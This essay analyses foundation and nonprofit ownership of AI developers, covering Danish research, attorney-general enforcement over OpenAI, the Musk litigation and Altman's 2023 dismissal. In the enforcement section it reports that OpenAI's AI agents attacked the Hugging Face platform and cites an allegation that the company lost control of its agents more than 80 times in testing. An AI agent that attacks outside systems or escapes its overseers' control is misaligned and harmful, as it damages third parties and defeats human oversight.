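Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, followed 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other Danish companies. To estimate how long each kind lasts, they used a standard method that multiplies together the chances of getting through each year of life:

chance of surviving past age *t* = (1 − *d*₁ ÷ *n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂ ÷ *n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₜ ÷ *n*ₜ)

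For each age, *n* is the number of companies that the researchers could still observe, and *d* is the number that closed or were absorbed by another company. If 10 of 100 companies close or are absorbed in their first year and 9 of the remaining 90 in their second, the chance of surviving past the second year is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

By this measure, 30% of foundation-owned companies survived past the age of 40, compared with 10% of the others. That comparison unfairly favors foundation-owned companies, because a typical founder might hand over a company when it is about 30 years old, and a company that failed at ten never had the chance to become foundation-owned. The gap is still very large among companies that had already reached 30, with about 70% of the foundation-owned ones surviving to 60, compared with 20% of the rest.

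Foundation-owned companies also borrow less. Equity, the part of a company's assets that it has not financed with debt, averaged 52% of assets at these companies and 42% at others. After the researchers adjusted for size, industry and profits, the difference was 11 percentage points. It was 8 points among large companies and 6 points compared with family firms. Low debt probably helps explain why foundation-owned companies survive so long, since a company that owes little can get through several bad years.

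Executives stay longer at foundation-owned companies. Departures are more frequent in the raw figures, but only because these companies have more executives who could leave. After a loss, departures rise more sharply at foundation-owned companies than at family firms, perhaps because a foundation's directors find it easier to dismiss a manager than a family does to dismiss a relative.

Some of the other differences were small. On an index of long-term behaviour in investment, employment and finance, which has a maximum of 1, foundation-owned companies averaged 0.48 and others 0.46. Thomsen and colleagues also found no clear difference between foundation-owned companies and family firms in the yearly risk of closing or merging. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a committed owner, whether or not that owner is a charity.

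#### Profit

Earlier Danish studies found that foundation-owned companies earned about the same return on shareholders' money as other companies, with less variation from year to year. Hansmann and Thomsen give several reasons for caution. One is that foreign companies often buy the most profitable Danish firms, which then leave the stock exchange and drop out of the comparison. Foundations usually refuse to sell, so the comparison mostly loses profitable companies with other owners, and this makes the foundation-owned companies look better than they should.

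A high average return can also be a sign that a company has too little money to invest. Suppose a company has two projects, one earning 15% and the other 9%, and its investors would be satisfied with 7%. If it can afford only the first, its average return is 15%. If it could raise enough for both, its average would fall but its total profit would rise. A company that avoids selling shares may look efficient because it has turned down good opportunities.

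Size matters as well. Large foundation-owned companies tend to be more profitable than their competitors, and small ones less so.

#### Distance between the boards

Hansmann and Thomsen also asked why some foundations do better than others. They studied 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. In each, a foundation held more than half of the votes. They gave each company a point for every one of these features:

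- No more than two of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board.
- The company has other shareholders, and its shares are not listed.
- The company's shares are listed on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation has a separate office.
- The foundation's charter gives it a general charitable purpose.

The highest possible score is 5, because a company's shares can't be both listed and unlisted. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, after adjusting for size, age, industry and year. This is a large difference, since the average return was 5%.

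Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4% on their assets, compared with 3.8% for those that shared more. Companies did best when some, but no more than a quarter, of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Those with no shared directors did worse than average, perhaps because their foundations knew too little about the business.

In an earlier version of the work, Hansmann and Thomsen suggested that distance turns a foundation's directors into "virtual owners", who judge the company as an outside investor would. Directors who also run the company have to judge their own decisions. The evidence on dismissals fits this idea. Each extra point on the index multiplied the odds of a change of chief executive in a given year by 1.6, and the link was stronger when profits were low.

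Profits may affect the boards instead, since a successful company can more easily afford separate directors and offices. The researchers tested this with 1998 data on 84 of the companies. A company's score in 1998 predicted its profits from 2003 to 2008, but its profits in 1998 did not predict its later score. That supports their explanation, although profits in a single year are a noisy measure.

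The link between the index and profits almost disappeared when the researchers compared each company only with itself over time. The boards changed so little in five years that this test could hardly have found an effect, but the finding therefore rests on differences between companies, which may differ in other ways too. The paper does not claim that a foundation could nearly double its company's returns by removing one shared director.

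### The selection problem

Founders usually choose foundation ownership for companies that have already done well, since few people would set up a permanent institution to preserve a failing business. If these companies continue to do well, foundation ownership may be the reason, or the companies may already have been excellent when the founders handed them over.

Hansmann and Thomsen answer that foundations had owned the companies in their sample for about four decades on average, so the benefits of a good start should have worn off if the foundations were bad owners. This is a fair reply to the idea that the companies owe their success to their founders' talent, but it is weaker if founders chose foundation ownership because of something lasting, such as a steady business that seldom needs new money from investors. Thomsen and colleagues accept that selection is very likely and that their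 data cannot separate its effect from that of ownership.

Denmark's savings banks come closer to a test, because the state created their foundations. A 1988 law let the banks, then cooperatives, become companies controlled by new foundations. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009, and some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks.

This seems to count against foundation ownership without a successful founder, but the banks differed in other ways. They had performed poorly for years before they converted. The law also required most of a foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board, the arrangement that was associated with low profits elsewhere. Denmark dropped that requirement in 2011, after lawmakers saw early results from Hansmann and Thomsen's research.

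### What carries over to AI developers

The Danish record gives some support to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Like the trustees, many Danish foundation directors choose their successors and have no share in the profits, and their companies have still done well for decades. The research is less favorable to OpenAI, where 82% of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The most profitable Danish companies had an overlap of 25% or less.

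The legal methods also apply to AI companies, because they don't depend on what a company makes. A foundation controls Novo Nordisk even though outsiders own most of its capital, and Bosch's votes and wealth have been held separately for decades.

#### The need for outside capital

Most foundation-owned companies grow with their own money. Without new shares, the most that a company's equity can grow in a year is:

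growth = *r* × (1 − *p*)

Here *r* is the return on equity, and *p* is the portion of profit the company pays out. A company that earns 10% and pays out a fifth of its profit can grow by 8% a year, which doubles its equity in about nine years. That can be enough for a brewer, but a company that is losing money has a negative *r*, so it can't grow this way.

AI developers need far more money than these companies did, and they need it much sooner. OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026 was about 220 times the total assets of the average company in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, which were about $500 million. Even Bosch, which is 140 years old, spent only about €12 billion on research, buildings and equipment in 2025, and it plans to have invested €2.5 billion in AI by the end of 2027. Thomsen and colleagues write that foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for most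 of their own expansion, so by that standard it suits AI developers badly.

The obvious way around this is to sell shares with few or no votes, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have raised very large sums without giving investors control of the board. But the Danish evidence does not show how well foundation control works when the foundation's stake becomes small. Profits in the sample were highest when the foundation owned between half and three quarters of the capital, and the OpenAI Foundation owns less than a quarter of OpenAI. Novo Nordisk's foundation has a similarly small stake, but its company was already very profitable and did not need investors to fund its operations.

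Mozilla's dependence on Google is also a warning for AI developers that rely on a few companies for computing power, even if those suppliers have no voting rights.

#### Founders and purposes

Danish founders mostly gave their companies away at the end of their careers, and many of their foundations no longer have family members on the board. At OpenAI and Anthropic, founders still run the business, and some own shares worth billions of dollars. Of the five cases, Patagonia is the most similar to the AI companies in this respect, and its founding family kept most of its influence.

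Danish foundations and the charities that control AI developers differ even more in purpose. A Danish foundation's first duty is usually to keep its company in business and financially healthy, and to give to charity from the profits, so long survival and low debt are good measures of whether it has done its job. A charity that controls an AI developer might have to delay the company's best product or accept that a competitor will overtake the company. A study could count that company as a failure even though the charity was doing what its founders intended.

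IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that foundation-owned companies in a 28-country study scored about 8 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings and remained financially competitive. This suggests that foundations may care about more than money. But these ratings cover matters such as pollution and working conditions, and were not designed to show whether an owner would stop its company from releasing a dangerous product.

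## Who can enforce a charity's purpose

In the United States, enforcing a charity's purpose falls mainly to state attorneys general. Unlike an ordinary company, a charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for neglecting its interests, and the people it is supposed to benefit usually can't sue either. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used this power to win about 20 commitments from OpenAI before its 2025 recapitalisation. California has since sued OpenAI over the safety of its tests, but under laws that apply to any business.

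### Who may go to court

OpenAI incorporated its charity in Delaware. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises the charity because it holds assets and does business in the state.

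These officials can ask a court to recover a charity's money, remove its directors or put someone else in charge. In 2018, after a jury verdict in a case brought by California's attorney general, a court removed the directors of the veterans' charity Wounded Warriors Support Group and appointed a receiver to run it.

In California, a charity's own directors can also sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the state's highest court let a minority of trustees challenge the majority's plan to change the kind of medicine the college taught. The court reasoned that an attorney general may never hear about misconduct that insiders can see. A director who sues may soon lose the seat, as Debra Turner did at a San Diego foundation, but in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) the same court ruled that she could continue her case.

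Delaware is less open to lawsuits by directors. In 2008 its highest court refused to let a director of an ordinary company sue on the company's behalf, partly because shareholders could do so. That reasoning may not extend to charities, which have no shareholders, but a director of the OpenAI Foundation who wanted to sue the other directors would probably prefer a California court.

Some charities have members who elect the board, but many have no voting members. In California, members with 10% of the votes, or any 20 members if that is fewer, can ask a court to remove a director.

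Donors generally can't sue over a completed gift, because the money is no longer theirs. They can keep a right to sue by attaching conditions to the gift. The L.B. Research and Education Foundation, for example, gave $1 million for a professorship at UCLA's medical school under an agreement that set out who could hold it. In 2005, a California appeals court allowed the foundation to sue over an alleged breach of those terms.

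Everyone else can only ask an attorney general to act. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. They could not force him to answer or sue. OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

### A former donor and former director

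Elon Musk was a former donor and former director of OpenAI when he sued it in 2024. He sought executives' shares for its charity under section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which lists who may ask a court to remedy a breach of a charitable trust.

| Who may sue under section 5142 | Musk's position |
|---|---|
| The charity, or a member on its behalf | He was not a member, and the judge had dismissed the claims he brought on the charity's behalf |
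| An officer of the charity | He was not one |
| A director of the charity | He had left the board in 2018 |
| Someone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, or a right to get them back | He qualified only if his gifts came with binding conditions |
| The attorney general, or someone the attorney general authorises | He sued in his own name |

*Turner* didn't help Musk, because Turner was still a director when she sued, and he had left the board six years before his suit. His remaining basis for suing was the conditions on his gifts. He cited the UCLA case, but L.B. Research had a written agreement about a particular professorship. Musk relied largely on messages and conversations about what OpenAI would become. Even if those created a binding condition, it might have allowed him to enforce only the terms of his own $38 million gift. It is hard to see how it would have let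 him claim Greg Brockman's shares for the charity.

Section 5142 also protects outsiders who do business with a charity. A court can't cancel a contract unless everyone who signed it is a party to the case, and even then it can't if one of them paid in good faith without knowing that the charity's assets were restricted. Musk wanted the court to reverse the recapitalisation, which involved many investors and employees he had not sued.

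Musk also asked the court to remove Sam Altman from the charity's board, but under section 5223, only a director, enough members or the attorney general can seek a director's removal. OpenAI pointed out that Musk was none of these, and that the attorney general had brought both of the cases Musk cited as precedents. The section also covers only directors, so it wouldn't have helped him remove Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit. Because OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation, a court might have applied Delaware's rules on removal instead.

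Such narrow rules prevent a competitor from giving a charity a small sum and then suing whenever the charity does something inconvenient, and Musk owned a competitor. But they also mean that a real breach may never reach a court if the attorney general does nothing and the directors agree with one another.

### Blue Cross and the price of a charity's business

Regulators have often had to decide what the public should get when a charity's business becomes a for-profit company. The best-known precedent is Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about 20% of the shares to the public for roughly $500 million.

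Blue Cross at first maintained that it owed the public nothing, since it was still a nonprofit and still owned the other 80%. Consumer groups objected that a business built with charitable tax exemptions was now working for private investors. The state's Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans, eventually insisted that the full value go to charity. The share sale gave the regulators a way to estimate that value:

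value of the charity's stake = price of the shares sold ÷ portion sold × portion kept

With the rounded figures, that is $500 million ÷ 20% × 80%, or $2 billion. When the conversion finished in 1996, two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, together received more than $3 billion in cash and WellPoint shares. A payment fixed at the 1993 price would have been about $1 billion smaller. Taking shares protects a charity from a low valuation but exposes it to a fall in the share price.

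OpenAI's charity also did better after outsiders intervened. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that press reports in January 2025 put the charity's proposed stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. The charity ended up with 26%, worth $130 billion. Much of the increase came from OpenAI's rising value, but at the final valuation of $500 billion, the proposed stake would have been worth only about $44 billion to $96 billion.

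Nobody has shown how much of the difference was due to the attorneys general. Musk may also have helped. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, more than three times the reported $30 billion. OpenAI rejected the bid and later called it a sham, but the bid made the lower figure much harder to defend.

### Could money replace control?

The Blue Cross foundations received wealth but no control of the insurer. In April 2025, the open letter *Not for Private Gain* argued against a similar exchange of control for wealth by OpenAI's charity. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, all Nobel laureates.

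Under one legal argument, control of OpenAI was itself a charitable asset that the nonprofit could never buy back. The argument rested partly on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which Delaware's highest court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. On that view, OpenAI's directors couldn't trade away their main means of pursuing its mission.

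They also doubted that the nonprofit would be paid for its control at all. OpenAI had described the deal as an exchange of the nonprofit's existing financial interest for shares, and a fair price for that interest would include nothing for the power to run the company.

The other main concern in the letter was enforcement. While the nonprofit ran OpenAI, the attorneys general could go to court if its directors neglected the mission. The 2024 plan would have left enforcement to shareholders, who usually want more profit.

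OpenAI had argued that it needed a simpler structure to compete with rivals that could offer investors and staff ordinary shares. Some of its own investors had also negotiated a right to take their money back if it didn't restructure. The argument deserves some weight, since control of a company that has fallen far behind may do little for the mission. But the signatories answered that investors' complaints were about the caps on profits, which OpenAI could change without ending the nonprofit's control. Later events support them on this point. In February 2026, with the caps gone and the nonprofit still in control, OpenAI raised $110 billion.

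#### How much control survived

The final deal kept the nonprofit in control, which is the obvious reply to the letter. Not for Private Gain, the coalition behind the letter, accepts that the deal was "a substantial improvement" on the 2024 plan but considers the nonprofit's control weaker than before. The nonprofit no longer manages the business or has a commitment that it will govern any AGI, and the company's duty to put the mission first on safety questions doesn't explicitly cover lobbying.

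Other shareholders can also remove directors the Foundation appointed. Each removal takes two thirds of the shareholder vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation holds about 22%, holders of roughly 86% of the remaining shares would have to agree. They couldn't choose the replacements, so this is mainly a way to punish a director who has cost investors a lot of money.

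Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit did dismiss Altman in 2023, which counts against this claim, but his return within days partly supports it.

### What the attorneys general required

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. Bonta's investigation lasted about a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Both agreed not to object to the recapitalisation, on conditions that largely overlap, but neither formally approved it. The table lists the main conditions.

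| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Notice | Tell Bonta at least 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission, a significant cut in the Foundation's special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California |
| Safety | Keep the Safety and Security Committee within the Foundation, with authority to halt the release of a model |
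| Independence | Have a majority of independent directors at the company, and at least two Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board |
| Access | Give the Foundation free use of the company's staff and technology, and let Bonta's office meet Foundation directors twice a year and senior executives every quarter |
| Remedies | Take disputes over the California agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco |

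The company must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The company's own compliance officer helps provide this training, even though one aim of the training is to remind directors that their duty is to the mission and not to private interests.

The notice rule would give Bonta 21 days to negotiate over a proposed sale of the company or ask a judge to stop it, but it doesn't let him veto the sale himself. The 21 days don't start until the notice is complete, and he can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

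The California Attorney General's memorandum sets no fine for breaking a promise, and a breach doesn't automatically undo OpenAI's recapitalisation. Attorney General Rob Bonta would have to persuade the court to order a remedy. His agreement not to object also depends on OpenAI having told him every important fact. If OpenAI hid one, he could argue that he is free to challenge the deal.

### Enforcement since the deal

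Jennings said after the deal that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The first major test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked the Hugging Face platform. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Delaware also served a subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

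On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards when it tested models it knew to be dangerous, and that it misled the public about its precautions. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

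Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on the accusation. If it is true, OpenAI's conduct is hard to reconcile with its promise in the memorandum to give his office timely information about its operations.

The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which Bonta could use against any AI company. These laws may be easier to apply here than charity law, because he doesn't have to prove that the Foundation's directors betrayed its purpose. But in a typical charity case, an attorney general sues directors to recover money for the charity. Here, any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of its charitable assets, and as a shareholder it would also bear about 22% of any penalty on the company.

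The complaint names no individual director as a defendant. Neither attorney general is publicly known to have asked a court to remove one.

Other officials have also focused on consumers. In June 2026 a group of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, ten attorneys general asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before any public offering.

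#### Disputes over the wording

Some of OpenAI's promises are ambiguous. The California memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director", besides the safety committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed, appointing Paul Christiano did not meet this requirement. Delaware asked only for two directors who don't sit on the company's board, and OpenAI clearly has them.

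Critics have also overstated what the memorandum requires. No clause obliges the Foundation to staff and fund the safety committee properly, although the *Report Card* says the memorandum does. The Foundation can demand help from the company's employees, whom the committee is supposed to oversee. An attorney general who wanted independent staff for the committee would have to argue that the directors' general duty of care requires it.

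### The limits of relying on attorneys general

State offices have very few people to oversee charities. A 2016 survey by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted about 355 full-time staff doing this work nationwide. The United States has more than a million charities, so each staff member had at least 2,800 to watch. OpenAI must pay for Bonta's experts only when they review one of the major changes that require notice. The memorandum provides no money for monitoring the company's daily operations, where the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack appeared.

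Attorneys general are also politicians, elected by voters in both California and Delaware. Pennsylvania's was running for governor when he went to court to stop the Hershey sale. Elections can make an official more responsive to voters, but voters are not always the people the charity serves. The first promise in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the introduction mentions jobs and tax revenue. These benefit Californians, but the charity is meant to serve all of humanity.

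Bonta and Jennings negotiated the conditions in private. California's attorney general must hold a public meeting before a nonprofit hospital sells itself to a for-profit company, but no such rule covered OpenAI. The memorandum relies on OpenAI's representation that the recapitalisation was financially fair to the charity, and Jennings's announcement names Moelis without giving its valuation. Bonta and Jennings may have won more concessions in private, since a company can discuss its weaknesses more freely there, but outsiders could not check whether 26% was a fair price. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that experts and advocates had concerns as soon as the terms came out.

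Filing deadlines are a problem mainly for private plaintiffs. Musk lost because he missed a three-year deadline, but a California attorney general generally has ten years to sue to recover charitable property. Brockman says he received his OpenAI stake in 2018, so Bonta or a successor might be able to seek it for the charity until 2028. Neither would face Musk's difficulty over standing.

The memorandum doesn't clearly rule out such a case, because Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalisation while reserving all his other rights. But he would have to explain why he didn't object when OpenAI turned Brockman's interest into ordinary shares. He would also need to prove that Brockman had obtained the stake through a breach of duty, a question that the jury in Musk's case never reached.

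## What nonprofit ownership does to incentives, funding and independence

Attorneys general rarely intervene in a charity's affairs, so whether the charity serves its purpose usually depends on the people who run the company and what they stand to gain or lose. Moving shares to a charity changes those incentives. It can also affect whom the company can hire, what it pays to raise money and who can put pressure on it.

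### What a delay costs each decision-maker

Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to hold back a new model because of a safety problem, and the delay would cut the company's value by 10%. What each decision-maker loses depends on the shares they hold:

loss = value of the holding × fall in the company's value

| Decision-maker | Holding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A charity with the OpenAI Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 | $167 billion | $16.7 billion |
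| An executive with a stake like Greg Brockman's | $30 billion | $3 billion |
| A trustee without shares, as at Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing | Nothing |

The charity's figure is approximate, because the Foundation's holdings include rights to shares, which can lose value faster than the shares themselves.

The charity loses the most money, but none of it belongs to its directors, while the executive personally loses $3 billion. Still, the executive can afford almost anything with the remaining $27 billion, whereas a charity that spends 5% of its assets each year would have $835 million less for grants. A conscientious director who thinks about the medical research that money would have funded may find the delay harder to accept than the executive does.

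A trustee who owns no shares loses no money when a model is delayed, and so can consider its danger without a personal financial stake. The risk is that such a trustee will order too many delays, including some that cost the company billions of dollars and make the model hardly any safer. But trustees still have legal duties and reputations to protect, and many Danish foundations have done well for decades under directors who had no share in the profits.

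In theory, the charity seems better placed, because it has a financial reason to consider the cost of a delay and a legal purpose that requires it to consider the harm. In practice, the financial loss would be easier to see than the benefit, because the charity's accounts would show a fall of $16.7 billion but not an accident that had been avoided.

### Moving the executive's shares to the charity

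If the executive gave the whole $30 billion stake to the controlling charity, a 10% fall would cost the executive nothing and the charity $19.7 billion. The combined loss would be the same as before, but the charity, which has the final say, would bear all of it.

That could change a decision. Suppose the charity's directors believe that an early release would do harm they would pay $18 billion to prevent. Before the gift, delaying the release would cost the charity $16.7 billion, so they would hold the model back. The gift doesn't make the model any less dangerous, but it raises the cost of delay to $19.7 billion, so they would release it.

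The gift may still be worthwhile, because executives make many decisions that the charity never sees, such as which test results to investigate and which to pass on to the board. Removing a $3 billion personal stake from those decisions could matter more than making the charity's existing stake 18% larger. This argument is weaker if the executive expects new shares to replace the donated ones.

An executive could avoid enlarging the charity's conflict by giving the shares to an unrelated charity with no power over the company. The controlling charity would still lose $16.7 billion from the delay, and the unrelated charity would lose $3 billion. This is the better gift for someone who mainly wants the company to make better decisions about safety. Elon Musk's demand in court was instead meant to return wealth that he believed belonged to OpenAI's charity.

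### Pay and recruitment

A young company can offer shares when it can't afford high salaries. Because employees usually earn the shares over several years, they also have a reason to stay. An AI developer that offered only salaries would have to compete for staff with rivals whose early employees have become billionaires.

Ilya Sutskever's career supports both sides of the argument about whether a charity needs to offer equity. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he testified that he turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, and that his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion. But OpenAI was a charity with no shares to offer when he joined, so the stake can't be what first attracted him.

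OpenAI had only a small research team then. By November 2023 it had about 770 employees, and it would be hard to find that many skilled people willing to give up a fortune. Charity ownership doesn't require them to, since OpenAI and Anthropic both pay staff partly in shares. But this gives employees, including those whose job is to say that a product isn't ready, a financial stake in the share price.

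#### A leader without equity

A stricter rule might apply only to top executives. Sam Altman has come close to following one by holding no direct equity in OpenAI, but he now considers this a mistake that made people trust him less. Dina reports that when an interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said this "would be closer to true". He said he wanted the most interesting and important job in the world and hoped to leave a mark.

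Altman has a point about trust, because people understand a chief executive who wants the share price to rise and can estimate how much a decision will earn or cost that person. They can't estimate this for someone who wants influence or a place in history. In November 2023 a venture capitalist told Fortune (2023) that Altman "might have some shadow equity" and wondered whether someone had arranged his dismissal to get OpenAI's structure overturned. The investor offered no evidence and called it musing, but a published shareholding would have left less room for such guesses.

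A large shareholding reassures investors because the leader will lose money with them if the share price falls. However, a charity may prefer a leader who can let it fall. Altman told the same interviewer that OpenAI was prepared to grow its revenue more slowly than it could, and that if missing profit targets hurt the share price, "Then it falls." His claim is easier to believe because he would lose almost nothing if the price fell.

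Altman's stakes in OpenAI's suppliers could influence him even though his stake in OpenAI is tiny. Banning a leader from owning company shares is therefore of limited use unless the board also deals with the leader's outside investments.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best-known test of nonprofit control over an AI developer began on November 17, 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that it had lost confidence in him. Altman also lost his board seat, and Brockman lost his position as chair.

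The four remaining directors were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at a security research centre at Georgetown University. All except Sutskever were independent and held no equity in OpenAI, so the board was close to the ideal of directors who can judge a company without gaining from its success.

The directors made OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. She tried to bring Altman and Brockman back, and Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, replaced her after two days, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Altman spent the weekend negotiating with the board but reached no agreement. Before the stock market opened on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group.

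By the end of that day, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wrote that the directors lacked "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". They also wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

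Sutskever had helped remove Altman, but he signed the letter too. According to CBS News, he testified in 2026 that he signed it to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors left, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on a new board. The new board gave Microsoft a seat as a non-voting observer, according to OpenAI. Altman rejoined the board only after a law firm had reviewed the events.

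#### The money at stake

OpenAI's employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. They were selling shares to Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, and possibly others, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

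Investors had even more to lose. Shontell thought that Thrive, Khosla Ventures and Sequoia might lose their entire investments, and she understood that one of the venture firms had helped draft the employees' letter. Microsoft also had good reason to want OpenAI to survive, because its products used OpenAI's models and OpenAI might have been unable to meet its obligations if too many people left.

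No one can tell how many employees signed because of the share sale. Many admired Altman, and others may have signed because nearly everyone around them had. The directors had also given employees little reason to stay, since they never clearly explained what Altman had done. Even Shear, whom the board had just hired, threatened to resign unless it gave him evidence of wrongdoing.

#### Formal power and practical power

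The nonprofit's legal power worked as its founders had designed it. Four board members dismissed Altman, the leader of one of the world's most valuable start-ups, and no investor had a vote to stop them. According to OpenAI, the law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

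The directors could choose who ran OpenAI, but they could not make anyone work for that person. Most of the company's value lay in its researchers' knowledge, and Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them all. A foundation that owned a brewery would be in a stronger position, because it would still have the brewery if the staff left.

Altman had almost no shares, so taking them away would not have helped the board. His power came from the loyalty of employees and the support of investors. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed Altman on the conditions he had set for returning. According to California Insider, these included replacing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. Microsoft therefore seems to have had considerable influence over the choice of the charity's directors, although it had no right to elect any of them.

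The episode is weaker evidence about what would happen in a dispute over safety, because WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This finding deserves some caution because OpenAI's new board had commissioned the review and wanted to keep Altman, but the firm also accepted that the old board had described its reasons accurately.

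The former directors' testimony is broadly consistent with that finding. Toner described a pattern of behaviour that included Altman's "resistance of board oversight", and Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Newsday. These complaints have some bearing on safety, because part-time directors rely on the chief executive to tell them about dangers. But they are very different from an order to stop a particular model.

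The board also handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that it had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners, completing a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that the board had not expected to destabilise the company. A board that published strong evidence of a dangerous product and had a respected successor ready might have kept many more of the staff. This is a guess, because no board of a leading AI developer has tried it.

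### Outside capital

Musk testified that he had not objected to OpenAI having a for-profit arm, but that "the tail shouldn't wag the dog". He said the arm was meant to limit its profits and to close once OpenAI had worked out how to build AGI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Investors dislike both conditions because they would lose their claim on the business just as it became most valuable.

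Ordinary shares remove that objection, which is why OpenAI's investors wanted them. Investors may still worry that the charity could use its control to give up profits. If they do, they will pay less for each share, and existing shareholders will bear the cost.

Suppose a company would be worth $800 billion under ordinary control, but investors value it at $720 billion because a charity chooses the directors. If it raises $100 billion, new investors would get 12.2% of the company at the lower value, compared with 11.1% at the higher one. A charity that owned 26% beforehand would end up with 22.8% instead of 23.1%.

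The charity gives up about 0.3 percentage points of the company to keep control, which seems small. It would give up a further stake in each later round, though, and a larger discount would increase the loss. If investors refused to buy at any price, the company would have to slow down or accept their terms.

Investors have so far been willing to fund AI companies whose boards they don't control. Anthropic called its structure "novel" on the first page of its S-1, and investors still bought roughly $90 billion of Class A shares in the offering. Those shares carry ordinary cash rights but little power over the board. OpenAI raised even more in February 2026, while its charity appointed every director.

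These sales took place when investors were competing to own AI companies. Buyers who expect a share price to double may not care who elects the directors. Investors would have more bargaining power over a company that was short of cash after a market crash, and could ask for vetoes or board seats in return for new money.

Even investors without votes can put pressure on a charity, as Microsoft did in 2023 by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. Rules about voting shares don't prevent this, but a charity can reduce the danger by making sure the company has several sources of money and computing power.

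### Selling shares to spread the risk

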